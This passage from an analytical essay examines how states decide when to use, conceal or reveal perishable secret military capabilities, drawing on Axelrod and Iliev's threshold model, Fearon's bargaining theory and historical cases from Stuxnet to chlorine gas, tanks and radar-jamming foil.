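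That was in 2019. *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece in The Spectator, claims that China has since caught up with the West or overtaken it. But even if that is true, the American lead in stealth aircraft lasted for many years after the F-117 raids on Baghdad in 1991, though it was public knowledge throughout. This counts against the CNAS report's claim that a technology almost always spreads soon after it is invented.

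Gilli and Gilli's argument leaves out simpler weapons, though. They say that imitation has become harder "especially for naval and aerial platforms" meant to operate against capable opponents. Robert Farley, replying in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), points out that states sign treaties against the spread of some weapons because technical difficulty isn't enough to stop it. He adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, though a state that can't copy a weapon may be able to buy one.

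A rival may be able to counter a weapon instead of copying it. Gilli and Gilli distinguish imitation from countermeasures, which can be much cheaper. Gady objected to them that an American aircraft carrier costs over $13 billion, while a missile that can attack one costs at most little more than $1 million. Mauro Gilli accepted this as a valid objection, but replied that China was also building carriers, which suggests that it doesn't think missiles are enough. An advantage in battle lasts only until a rival copies or counters the weapon, so a weapon that takes thirty years to copy may still give only a short advantage.

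A zero-day's advantage is easy to lose because someone who learns of the flaw can repair it or build their own attack. Ablon and Bogart found that developers took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. If states feel pressed to use secret leads early, that pressure should be strongest for clandestine capabilities like this and weak for large, complex weapons.

### When to use up a surprise

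Axelrod was interested in cracked codes, double agents and new weapons, all of which can surprise an enemy but may stop working once used. A double agent who has won the enemy's trust can mislead it about a minor operation now or a major one later. His controllers may lose him if they use him for the minor operation, but if they save him for the major one, the enemy may discover him first.

Axelrod illustrated the value of waiting with a dice game. The values he gives fit a game in which a player pays $3.50 for each roll and, when he stops, collects $3 for each pip showing. A player who stops at the first roll makes $7 on average. One who rolls until he gets a three or better makes $8.25. One who holds out for a six pays for so many rolls that he loses $3 on average. The player should set a threshold, the lowest roll he will accept, that is neither too low nor too high.

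Axelrod and Iliev adapted this to computer attacks. Each year has its stakes, which measure how much the owner would gain by using the capability that year. They might be low in a quiet year and high in a war. The owner knows the current stakes and how often different stakes occur, but not what next year will bring. It sets a threshold and uses the capability only when the stakes reach it. The value of following this policy is:

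V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S)]

The symbols mean:

- V: the total value of the capability to its owner, counting future uses
- s: the stakes this year
- T: the threshold, or lowest stakes at which the owner will use the capability
- Pr(s ≥ T): the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold
- G(T): the average gain from a use, given that the stakes have reached the threshold
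- w: the discount rate, or how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today
- P: persistence, the chance that the capability still works next year if the owner doesn't use it
- S: stealth, the chance that it still works next year if the owner does use it

The formula above comes from two cases. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains G(T) and has a chance S of still having a working capability next year, so that year is worth G(T) + wSV. In any other year, the owner gains nothing but has a chance P of keeping the capability, so that year is worth wPV. Setting V equal to the average of these two values, weighted by how often each case occurs, and solving for V gives the formula.

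In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, a die decides the stakes, so each value from 1 to 6 is equally likely. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using the capability halves its chance of surviving, so S = P/2. If persistence is 0.9 and the threshold is 3, the stakes reach the threshold in two years out of three. The average of 3, 4, 5 and 6 is 4.5, so the top of the fraction is 2/3 × 4.5, or 3. The bottom is 0.19 + 0.27, or 0.46, which gives a value of 6.52. The table shows the value of every threshold for a capability that fades fast and for one that lasts.

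| Threshold | Value if P = 0.3 | Value if P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (use at once) | **4.05** | 5.88 |
| 2 | 3.96 | 6.32 |
| 3 | 3.66 | **6.52** |
| 4 | 3.13 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 3.88 |

When persistence is 0.3, the owner should use the capability at once, whatever the stakes. When it is 0.9, the owner should wait until the stakes reach 3. A zero-day with the average life in the RAND study has a persistence close to 0.9. If the Exodus executive is right about shelf lives, the figure is close to 0.3.

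Stealth has the opposite effect. An owner who can use a capability and probably keep it has less reason to save it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

Rare but very important events also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6. With a persistence of 0.9, the owner should now wait for a roll of 5 instead of 3, because the stakes are so much higher in a major war or crisis than in an ordinary year. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs look more like this second die. If so, states should hold back their secret capabilities more often than the simple table suggests.

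They also warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake, since a potential attacker may be saving its best tools for something bigger. If Brevia has never used a system like Arden's, that is weak evidence that it doesn't have one. Axelrod made a similar point in 1979, arguing that leaders may be too confident in their predictions of opponents just when the stakes get large.

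He also noted a reason to use a surprise in peacetime. A spy's cover or a secret weapon may be as likely to fail in a year of peace as in a year of war, but important events are less frequent in peace. The owner is therefore more likely to lose the capability before the next important event, so it becomes more attractive to use it now for something smaller, such as misleading a rival about what weapons to buy.

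### Why real haste takes two beliefs

In the table, a state that wrongly uses a lasting capability at once loses only about a tenth of its value, getting 5.88 instead of 6.52. The loss is small because the only downside of use in the model is the risk of losing the capability. An attack on another state's military networks has other risks, since Brevia might retaliate or a war might start. Adding these harms to the model shows when an error about the size or duration of a lead makes a state act too soon. Axelrod and Iliev do not do this calculation, but their equation makes it easy.

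Suppose each use of the system reduces Arden's gain by 4, so an attack when the stakes are 6 brings a net gain of 2. Persistence is really 0.9, and everything else is as before. Arden does best with a threshold of 5, which is worth 1.54. Now suppose Arden overrates the size of its lead and thinks every attack would achieve twice as much as it really would, or underrates how long the lead will last and thinks persistence is only 0.3. The next table shows the threshold Arden would choose under each belief and what that choice would really be worth.

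| What Arden believes | Threshold it chooses | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 5 | 1.54 |
| The stakes are twice as high | 4 | 1.27 |
| Persistence is 0.3 | 5 | 1.54 |
| Both | 3 | 0.72 |

If Arden's only mistake is to underestimate how long its lead will last, its policy doesn't change. An attack when the stakes are 4 would bring a gain of 4 and a loss of 4, so it isn't worth making however soon the system will stop working. (The choice is close, since on this belief a threshold of 5 appears to be worth 0.65 and a threshold of 4 appears to be worth 0.63.) If Arden's only mistake is to overestimate the size of its lead, it becomes somewhat less patient and loses about a sixth of the value.

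The two errors together lose Arden more than half the value. When the stakes are 3, Arden thinks an attack would gain 6 and lose 4, for a net gain of 2. It would wait for a better year if it expected the system to last, but it thinks the system will soon be useless, so it attacks. The attack actually gains 3 and loses 4, so Arden would have been better off doing nothing. While the system works, Arden attacks in two years out of three, when it should attack in only one.

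Overrating the size of its lead hurts Arden even if it is right that the lead will be short. With a true persistence of 0.3, the threshold of 3 that Arden would choose is worth 0.41, compared with 0.65 for the best threshold.

These results depend on the cost of using the capability. If that cost is zero, believing that the lead will be short is enough to cause haste, as the earlier table showed. With a cost of 1 instead of 4, believing that persistence is 0.3 lowers the best threshold from 4 to 2, even if the state judges the stakes correctly. So a state might hurry to use a perishable capability for spying, where that cost is low, and still refuse to use it for an attack that could start a war.

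A state that is sure of a lasting lead can therefore wait, even if it overrates that lead considerably, while one that thinks its lead is large but short-lived will hurry. Holding both of those last beliefs is harder than it may seem, because if Brevia is really far behind, it should need a long time to catch up. A state that thinks its rivals are backward will usually expect to stay ahead, as the German physicists at Farm Hall did.

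The two beliefs fit together best when the owner fears losing the capability to a leak or a software fix, since neither requires the rival to match the owner's work. A small team in Brevia could close a flaw that Arden spent years learning to exploit. But Arden's ministers have been told that rivals will have a similar system within a year. A similar system in Brevia would shorten the useful life of Arden's only if Brevia used it to find and fix flaws in its own networks, and not just to attack Arden.

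### Stuxnet

Axelrod and Iliev tested their model on the Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plant. The worm used four zero-days to get onto computers from a flash drive, to spread between machines that shared a printer, and to take full control of a machine. Axelrod and Iliev judged that its persistence was low because it relied on so many flaws. The average life from the RAND study implies a chance of about 57 per cent that all four flaws would survive a year. The risk of losing at least one is real, but it makes early use much less urgent than a persistence of 0.1 or 0.3 would.

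The worm's stealth was good. It made some of the centrifuges speed up in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them outright, while the control panel showed nothing unusual. It erased itself when it had finished. It went undetected for 17 months, much longer than the average of 312 days that Axelrod and Iliev cite for attacks that use zero-days.

The stakes were also high. Axelrod and Iliev point out that delaying Iran's enrichment was worth much more before Iran could build a nuclear weapon than afterwards. When persistence is low, stealth is good and the stakes are high, the model predicts use as soon as possible, which is apparently what happened.

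Stuxnet is a weaker test than it looks, because all three conditions favoured prompt use. If the stakes were high enough, the attackers would have used the worm promptly even if it could have lasted for ten years. The case fits the idea that a fading capability creates pressure to use it early, but it can't show that the pressure made any difference. The time limit may also have come from Iran's progress towards a bomb and had little to do with the worm's secrecy.

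The attack temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and Axelrod and Iliev put the total delay at about six months. They think the planners may have given too little weight to the risk that the code would escape. Its escape set a precedent for using computer attacks to sabotage industry, but it also usefully warned the United States and other countries that their own industrial control systems were open to attack.

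The die-roll example shows how much this oversight can matter. Suppose planners have a capability with a persistence of 0.9 and forget to count a cost of 4 for each use. They will choose a threshold of 3, which is best when use is free. With the cost included, that policy is worth only 0.72, the same as Arden got from its two errors together. Planners who are right about the size and duration of their lead can still act too soon if they overlook the cost of an attack.

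Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to three other cases, with mixed results. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but Aramco noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. A state can rush for reasons unrelated to a fading advantage. Mistakes in the code suggest that Iran prepared the attack in haste, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to its wish to show people at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

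The second case is everyday Chinese computer espionage, which continued even when the stakes were not especially high. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have thought its tools would soon stop working, or may have expected many victims not to notice them. Either would justify using the tools without waiting for higher stakes. But an analyst who can choose the values for persistence and stealth after seeing what a state did can make the model fit almost any timing.

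The third case goes against the model. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, materials that electronics makers need, halted its exports. Japan released the captain within three days. China's hold on the market was no secret and could probably have lasted for years if left unused. After the cutoff, Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for something more important. If they are right, a state can use up an advantage on a small dispute even when it expects that advantage to last.

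### What the model leaves out

Both versions of the model assume that the stakes do not depend on whether the owner uses the capability, as Axelrod says in a footnote. That is reasonable for a spy who passes on one false report, but much less so for an attack on another country's air defences, which could start a war. If Arden attacks when little is at stake, it may create the kind of crisis it should have saved its system for.

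The model also uses average outcomes, but a state may not recover from a lost war, so it may care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average one. It would then have reason to be more cautious than the equation implies if the worst outcome comes from attacking, and less cautious if it comes from facing a stronger Brevia later without a working system.

Most importantly, the rival in the model does nothing except, perhaps, find and repair the flaw. Axelrod and Iliev leave a model with two active sides to future research. They do consider what happens when people in general search harder for flaws, for example because the market pays more for zero-days. Persistence then falls, so owners lower their thresholds and use what they have sooner.

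The same could happen between two states. Suppose Brevia hears a rumour about Arden's system and starts checking its networks more thoroughly. Arden's ministers see the checks and conclude that their system will stop working sooner than they had thought. If they also overrate what it can do, they now have a stronger reason to use it early, even though Brevia was only trying to protect itself.

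## Why hidden strength is hard to bargain with: conceal, reveal or strike

In the threshold model, only Arden makes a decision, which is when to use its system. A real rival can make concessions, and Arden would often rather have a concession than a war. Suppose both states claim an offshore gas field. If the system makes Arden much stronger, Arden should be able to negotiate for most of the field without attacking. But first it has to convince Brevia that it is stronger, and the proof may show Brevia's engineers which flaws to repair.

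The usual starting point for this problem is the general puzzle of why wars are fought, since both sides could avoid the costs of war by agreeing on the result beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them from agreeing. In his example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

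Mistaken beliefs can remove this room for agreement. If both players were sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. Fearon doesn't think ignorance alone can explain a war, though. Each side knows that the other has secrets, so each should distrust its own estimate, and both could gain by sharing what they know. The obstacle is that each has reasons to mislead the other. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so rivals have little reason to believe a strong state when it says it is strong. A strong state may also hide its strength to keep the benefit of surprise.

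### Bargaining with a weapon that Arden can't show

Suppose the gas field is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 20. Brevia thinks each side would have an even chance of winning. Arden believes its system, while secret, raises its chance to 95 per cent. If Arden proves the system exists, Brevia repairs its networks and the odds return to even. Suppose also that when the two sides agree about the odds, they settle halfway between the worst terms each would accept.

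| What Arden does | Its chance of winning a war | What it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the system and negotiates | 95%, but Brevia thinks 50% | About 50, and never more than 70 |
| Proves that the system exists and negotiates | 50%, after Brevia's repairs | 50 |
| Attacks by surprise | 95% | 95 − 20 = **75** |

Brevia expects to get 30 from a war, so it will never concede more than 70. Arden expects 75 from a war, so it would rather attack than accept 70. Yet both would do better than in a war if Arden took 85 and Brevia kept 15. Arden would gain 10 compared with fighting. Brevia would gain 30, because a war against the working system is really worth 5 − 20, or −15, to it. Brevia refuses this settlement only because it doesn't know about the system.

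The secret has to be large for this to happen. No settlement can satisfy both sides if

p − q > a + b

where p is the chance of victory that Arden gives itself, q is the chance that Brevia gives Arden, and a and b are the two sides' costs of war as fractions of what is at stake. Here p − q is 0.45 and the costs add up to 0.40. If a war cost each side 25 instead of 20, there would be room for a deal again, although Arden would still have to ask for more than 70 without being able to say why.

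Arden is just as tempted to attack if its belief in the system is false. If its true chance of winning is only 60 per cent, the attack is worth 40, and Arden would have done better to take half the field.

Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own little-tested army had improved. Almost all historians who have studied the case closely think the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. Japan's hidden advantage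 was a good army and a good plan rather than a new weapon, but it still had to choose between persuading its rival and keeping its surprise.

### A promise that Brevia can't make

Fearon describes a second obstacle, which can cause a war even if both sides know all about the system. Suppose the gas field brings in 10 a year and each state values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole future income is worth 100. Arden's chance of winning a war is 95 per cent this year, but everyone knows that the system will stop working and the odds will be even from next year.

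If Arden attacks now, it can expect 75, as before. To prevent the attack, Brevia could offer all of this year's income, which is 10. From next year, though, Arden could expect only 30 from a war, so Brevia would have no reason to offer more than that. An offer of 30 next year is worth 27 today, so peace would be worth 37 to Arden in total. Brevia might promise more now, but nobody could make it keep the promise once the system had stopped working. Even if Arden could count on half the field from next year, peace would be worth only 10 + 45, or 55.

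Fearon's general condition for a preventive war of this kind is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value of next year's income compared with this year's, and c is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of the disputed income. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 0.40, and the right side is 2 × 0.01, or 0.02.

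Arden can have a preventive motive even if it expects Brevia to catch up but not overtake it. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

This result relies heavily on the assumption that the winner keeps the prize for good. If victory gave Arden the field for only one year, after which the two sides divided it equally, an attack would be worth 9.5 + 45 − 20, or 34.5, compared with 55 for peace. A break-in that blinds Brevia's air defences for one night gives Arden a strong preventive motive only if Arden can turn that night into a lasting gain.

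### How fear of attack feeds on itself

So far, only Arden has considered attacking. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling studied what happens when each side fears that the other might strike. His best-known illustration is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether a small initial danger could grow in this way between two rational players, through a "multiplier" effect.

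An invented example shows how fear of attack could grow. Neither Arden nor Brevia knows how nervous the other's leaders are. Each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other's leaders will attack in any case, a 15 per cent chance that they will attack only if they think their own risk of being attacked is at least 10 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that they will attack only if they think that risk is at least 25 per cent. Each sees a 55 per cent chance that the other's leaders are calmer and would attack only if they thought the risk was at least 60 per cent.

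Each side starts from the 10 per cent danger that the other will attack. That is enough to make the most nervous leaders attack, which raises the danger to 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, the next most nervous group would attack too, which raises it to 45 per cent. It stops there because the calmer leaders would still wait. If the danger had started at 9 per cent, it would have stayed there, so a little reassurance at the start can prevent a lot of fear.

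Fearon cites Robert Powell's argument that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. Fearon himself thinks that if two states each wanted to attack only if the other was going to, they could easily resolve the matter by talking. This would be harder for Arden, because it would have to discuss a system it is trying to hide.

A large first-strike advantage causes a different problem, because each side may want to attack even if it thinks the other is peaceful. Suppose the field is worth 100, war costs each side 20, and whoever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 50 to either side, so each must get more than half the field to prefer peace, which is impossible. If the attacker's chance is 60 per cent, both sides prefer peace under any split that gives each more than 40. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, first-strike advantages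 rarely outweigh the costs of war, but even small ones leave less room for a deal and so can contribute to wars that start for other reasons. In 1914 European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of striking first. Yet Fearon finds that they didn't worry about first-strike advantages until late in the crisis, and that the political costs of appearing to start the war still weighed against attacking first.

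Secrecy can delay this kind of fear, because Brevia can't fear a system it has never heard of. A rumour is more dangerous than either complete secrecy or full knowledge, because it can frighten Brevia into considering an attack while leaving it with too little information to work out what concessions would be worth making.

### What a rival does about hidden investment

Brevia may also worry about a system that Arden hasn't finished or even started. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, treats a shift in power as the result of a state's choice to invest in weapons. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready. When that threat is credible, the state doesn't invest, and there is peace. If the rival can't see the investment, the state may be tempted to invest, and the rival may start a preventive war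 without knowing whether the state has done so.

Suppose Brevia would lose 60 if Arden finished the system, and 25 if Brevia attacked to stop it. If Brevia could see into the laboratory, it would attack only if Arden were building the system. Arden would know this and might well decide not to build it. If Brevia can't see into the laboratory and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Arden is building the system, its expected loss from waiting is 30. Brevia therefore attacks, and half the time Arden was building nothing. If Brevia put the chance at 40 per cent, its expected loss from waiting would be 24, and it would hold back.

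Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq did not have the weapons programmes that the United States suspected. An innocent state has trouble averting an attack, because a state with something to hide would issue the same denials. Under their argument, a hidden programme doesn't always lead to war, since a rival has no reason to attack if doing so would hurt it more than the weapon would. But secrecy can endanger Arden even if Arden never plans to use its system.

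### Revealing a weapon instead of using it

Arden's dilemma depended on assuming that proof would destroy the system's whole advantage. Suppose instead that Brevia can repair only some of its weaknesses, so that revealing the system lowers Arden's chance of winning from 95 to 80 per cent. Arden can then expect 60 from a war and Brevia 0. A settlement halfway between the two sides' worst acceptable terms gives Arden 80, more than the 75 it would get from a surprise attack. With these costs, Arden does better by revealing the system as long as its chance of winning afterwards stays above 75 per cent.

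Brodie analyzed this choice without mathematics. He distinguished demonstrations of what a state intends from demonstrations of what it can do, and thought that showing a new weapon usually carried less political risk than making a threat. But showing the weapon also gave away information. The bombing of Hiroshima, which he counted as a demonstration as well as an act of war, revealed that the atomic bomb existed, which was the most important secret about it.

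Once a rival knows that a complicated weapon exists, it learns little from further talk unless it also gets blueprints, test results or a working model. Brodie complained that American officers had to avoid mentioning radar long after the enemy was known to be using its own. Arden might likewise be able to describe what its system does without naming any flaw, though even that description could prompt Brevia to start checking its networks.

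Brodie made two exceptions to his rule against revealing a weapon that the enemy can easily counter. A state that expects an attack might reveal a device that would upset the attacker's plan. The attacker could counter it within months, but might meanwhile put off the war, perhaps for good. An aggressor might reveal a weapon to force a quick concession before the victim had time to respond. Brodie thought both situations unlikely. Britain could have revealed its search radar to shake Göring's confidence in the Luftwaffe, and Germany could have revealed its magnetic mine to frighten Britain. He judged neither disclosure would have been impressive enough to decide between war and peace.

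How much a demonstration impresses a rival depends on what the rival fears. In Brodie's view, a fast American bomber able to carry atomic bombs deep into the Soviet Union would have alarmed Soviet leaders more than a revolutionary submarine would. The submarine might even have pleased them, since they could hope to copy it and had more use for submarines than the United States did. A demonstration also works better when the state has many of the weapons rather than only a prototype, and when tension is high. It may frighten allies and the state's own public more than it frightens the enemy.

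### When disclosure pays

More recent work treats disclosure as part of a peacetime rivalry that may last for decades. Mahnken (2020) warns in *Selective Disclosure* that a rival that doesn't account for secret American forces may be overconfident and so more willing to attack. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, summed up the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." His summary leaves open which weapons to reveal and which to conceal.

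Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace or duplicate what it might lose, and if it doubts that the adversary can respond with a countermeasure. They test this mainly on the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines, and find that the case fits. In the numerical example, both conditions help keep Arden's chance of winning above 75 per cent after it reveals the system.

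Two smaller cases in Green and Long's earlier article show the difference. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. This revealed that the United States could listen in. But the capability was useful rather than unique, and changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union. The air defence forces were also slow-moving and powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

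The other case is CANOPY WING, a programme that the United States allegedly developed in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including its control of nuclear forces. It could have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret. The account comes from East German intelligence sources, which makes it weaker evidence than the public release of the radio intercepts. Arden's system looks more like CANOPY WING than the intercepts.

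Deception may let a state avoid choosing between concealing a capability and revealing it. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth, but that could also be because stealth was hard to counter, whatever the Soviets believed about it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly recommends showing rivals what a force can do, such as hitting ships from a certain distance, while hiding the technical details. He adds that impressions can differ from real strength. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while some better American ships looked feeble because their missiles were inside the hull.

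A state can also take advantage of rivals' ignorance by bluffing. Mahnken suggests hinting at breakthroughs that don't exist, to undermine an enemy's confidence or make it waste money. But Fearon's argument implies that the more often states hint at imaginary weapons, the less reason a rival has to believe a state that reveals a real one. That state may then have to give away more details to be believed, or fight to prove its strength.

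Disclosure can also spread a technology, a problem David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised with Green and Long in an exchange published as Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*. A rival that learns something is possible may build its own version, and so may states that had no part in the original dispute. The two tests cover only some of this danger, because a capability can be hard to counter and still easy to copy. Arden's system might be both, since it can find new flaws and a thief could copy its weights. But rivals may make the discovery anyway, so the right comparison is between how fast a technology spreads with disclosure and how fast it would have spread without it.

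Green and Long are mainly concerned with long rivalries in peacetime. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 study for the Washington think tank CSIS, look at crises. They use formal models and historical cases to work out when a state might reveal a secret military capability, and identify three situations:

- **Instead of military action.** Arden might show Brevia that it can reach the air-defence command and hope to get concessions without an attack.
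- **To reduce the risk in a test of nerve.** If each side is raising the danger of war to make the other back down, a convincing disclosure might end the contest sooner.
- **To make up for weakness on the battlefield.** A state whose ordinary forces are losing might reveal something that makes its enemy think again.

These findings weaken the claim that the owner of a secret weapon can only stay silent or attack in a crisis. But they describe when disclosure makes sense for the state that discloses, not how often it works. Brevia might still not believe Arden, or it might believe Arden and strike before the system could do any harm.

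### How rare pre-emptive wars are

States seem rarely to attack because they fear the other side will strike first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in 1967.

Counts that include preventive wars are much higher. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classes between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. The share was between 15 and 18 per cent from 1815 to 1900, and between 30 and 39 per cent after 1945. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, said that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. These figures differ partly because it is hard to say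 why a war began, but they suggest that states go to war much more often because they fear decline than because they fear attack.

Reiter's count is good evidence against the idea that mutual fear usually ends in war, and especially against Schelling's spiral, since states have been through many tense crises and nearly all of them ended without a pre-emptive attack. It is less informative about secret leads. A state that attacks because its new weapon will soon stop working isn't acting pre-emptively, so the attack wouldn't be among Reiter's three cases even if the weapon was the main reason for it. His 67 wars also don't show how often states left a perishable secret weapon unused, which we would need to know to judge how strong the temptation to use one is. And the count covers only wars, so it would leave out an attack like Stuxnet.

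## What states have done with secret weapons

Reiter's count leaves out what a weapon's owners believed and who wanted to use it early, but historians have often worked out both in individual cases. The best-known cases come from the two world wars, when the owners were already fighting, so their leaders had to decide when to use a weapon but rarely whether to start a war with it.

### Chlorine at Ypres

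In the spring of 1915 German soldiers dug more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine into their trenches near Ypres, in Belgium, and waited for the right wind. Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry, so it could expect its enemies to take months to produce as much gas. On 22 April the soldiers opened the valves along about four miles of front. The French and Algerian troops opposite died or fled, leaving a gap in the line. German infantry advanced about two miles and stopped at nightfall, because they were wary of their own gas and had no reserves.

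Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the gas programme, later complained that the generals had treated the attack as an experiment. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, did want to test the weapon, but he also wanted a diversion while he moved troops to the Russian front. He had little faith in gas, so he saw no reason to keep divisions ready to exploit it. If he wasted the surprise, it was because he underrated the weapon, whereas the argument about secret leads predicts that he would overrate it.

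The secret was already leaking. About a week before the attack, a German deserter described the cylinders to the French, who took little notice. But the timing of the attack depended mainly on the wind and on Falkenhayn's plans for Russia. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army further south, is the only person known to have thought hard about imitation, and he used it as an argument against gas. He pointed out that the Allies would copy the weapon and that the wind in Flanders usually blew towards the German lines.

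Within days of Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915, Allied soldiers were breathing through wet cloths, and in September Britain released its own chlorine at Loos. *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) describes how people before the war had imagined gas as a weapon that could not be defended against. By the end of the war, most of the combatants thought it no more of a threat than high explosive. With reserves, the Germans might have taken Ypres in the April attack. They were less likely to have won much more, since the Allies could bring up reinforcements by rail faster than men could advance on foot behind a gas cloud.

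### Tanks on the Somme

The British called their new armoured vehicles "tanks" so that people would take them for water carriers. In February 1916 Ernest Swinton, an officer who had promoted the vehicles, advised the army to hide them until it had enough for one great attack alongside infantry, rather than use them in small numbers as they came from the factory. Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, had 49 when he used them on 15 September, in the middle of the Battle of the Somme. Only 32 reached their starting points, and many of those soon broke down or got stuck. A few helped the infantry capture the village of Flers, but there was no breakthrough.

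Winston Churchill, an early backer of the tank, thought it was wrong to reveal such a secret on such a small scale, in a battle that would decide nothing. The French were building tanks too and had wanted Britain to wait. Critics have made a similar charge about the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where Britain first used tanks in large numbers. Isegoria's *Many people in this country believe secret weapons are proper public news* (2026) quotes a naval tactics textbook that mentions the view that Britain squandered the technology before working out the tactics for it.

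Haig's defenders reply that only a battle could show what was wrong with the machines. No training ground in England had the churned mud of the Somme. If Britain had saved several hundred tanks of the first type for 1917, they might all have failed in the same ways on the same day. The disclosure also did less harm than Churchill feared. The Germans soon used armour-piercing bullets and field guns against tanks, but they built only about twenty of their own and first used them in battle in March 1918. At Cambrai, more than a year after the secret was out, the Germans had learned from British prisoners that an attack was coming, but its scale still surprised them, as did the arrival of hundreds of tanks without the usual long bombardment.

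The second part of this defence is stronger than the first. Haig had hoped for about 150 tanks and a decisive success rather than a modest trial, and the value of the lessons became clear only afterwards. Still, he was in a hurry because the offensive had been going badly since July and winter was coming. Nobody seems to have hurried him by warning that Germany was about to build tanks.

Germany's magnetic mines are a better example of premature use. They lay on the seabed and exploded when a steel ship passing above disturbed the earth's magnetic field. Isegoria lists them among the disappointments of the Second World War, because Germany used them against shipping in British estuaries before it had made enough. In November 1939 a German aircraft dropped one on a mudflat in the Thames estuary. British experts took it apart, and the navy began to fit ships with electric cables that cancelled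 their magnetism. With a larger stock, Germany could have sunk many more ships before the British found a countermeasure.

### Window and Düppel

A strip of foil about half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects the radar's signal strongly, so an aircraft can fill the enemy's screens with false echoes by dropping thousands of strips. Britain and Germany both worked this out, and called the strips Window and Düppel respectively. According to Armed Forces Journal, each side held back from using them for fear that the other would copy the idea, not knowing that the other already had it. Copying would have been very easy, since anyone who found a strip could measure it.

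Britain had Window, foil strips that confused radar, ready in the spring of 1942 but did not use it for more than a year. R. V. Jones, the intelligence scientist, wanted to use it to protect British bombers, but the people responsible for Britain's air defences feared that German bombers could use it against Britain. By the summer of 1943 the German air force was sending few bombers to Britain, while the RAF was sending hundreds to Germany, so Britain had much more to gain than to lose. On the night of 24 July the RAF dropped Window on the way to Hamburg and lost 12 of 791 bombers. At the loss rate of about 6 per cent in earlier raids on the city, it would have lost nearly 50.

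The Germans immediately relied more on fighter pilots who searched by eye for bombers lit by the fires and searchlights. By early 1944, many of their night fighters carried a new radar with a longer wavelength, which strips of the old length did not confuse. British losses rose again. German bombers used Düppel over Britain that winter, but there were too few bombers for it to matter much.

Each side wrongly thought it had a secret lead in foil, so both overrated their leads, as in the argument's first claim. But the mistake made them cautious, because each believed it had a secret worth keeping. If each had known about the other's foil, it would have had no secret to protect, and it might have feared that the enemy would use foil first on any night. Window also became more valuable while it sat in storage, because the balance between the two bomber forces shifted in Britain's favour. But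 many British aircrew died during the wait, in a year when foil could have protected them.

The United States was similarly careful with the proximity fuze, which explodes a shell near its target. According to Isegoria, American forces could use the fuze only over water for much of the war, so that the Germans could not recover one and turn the technology against American bombers.

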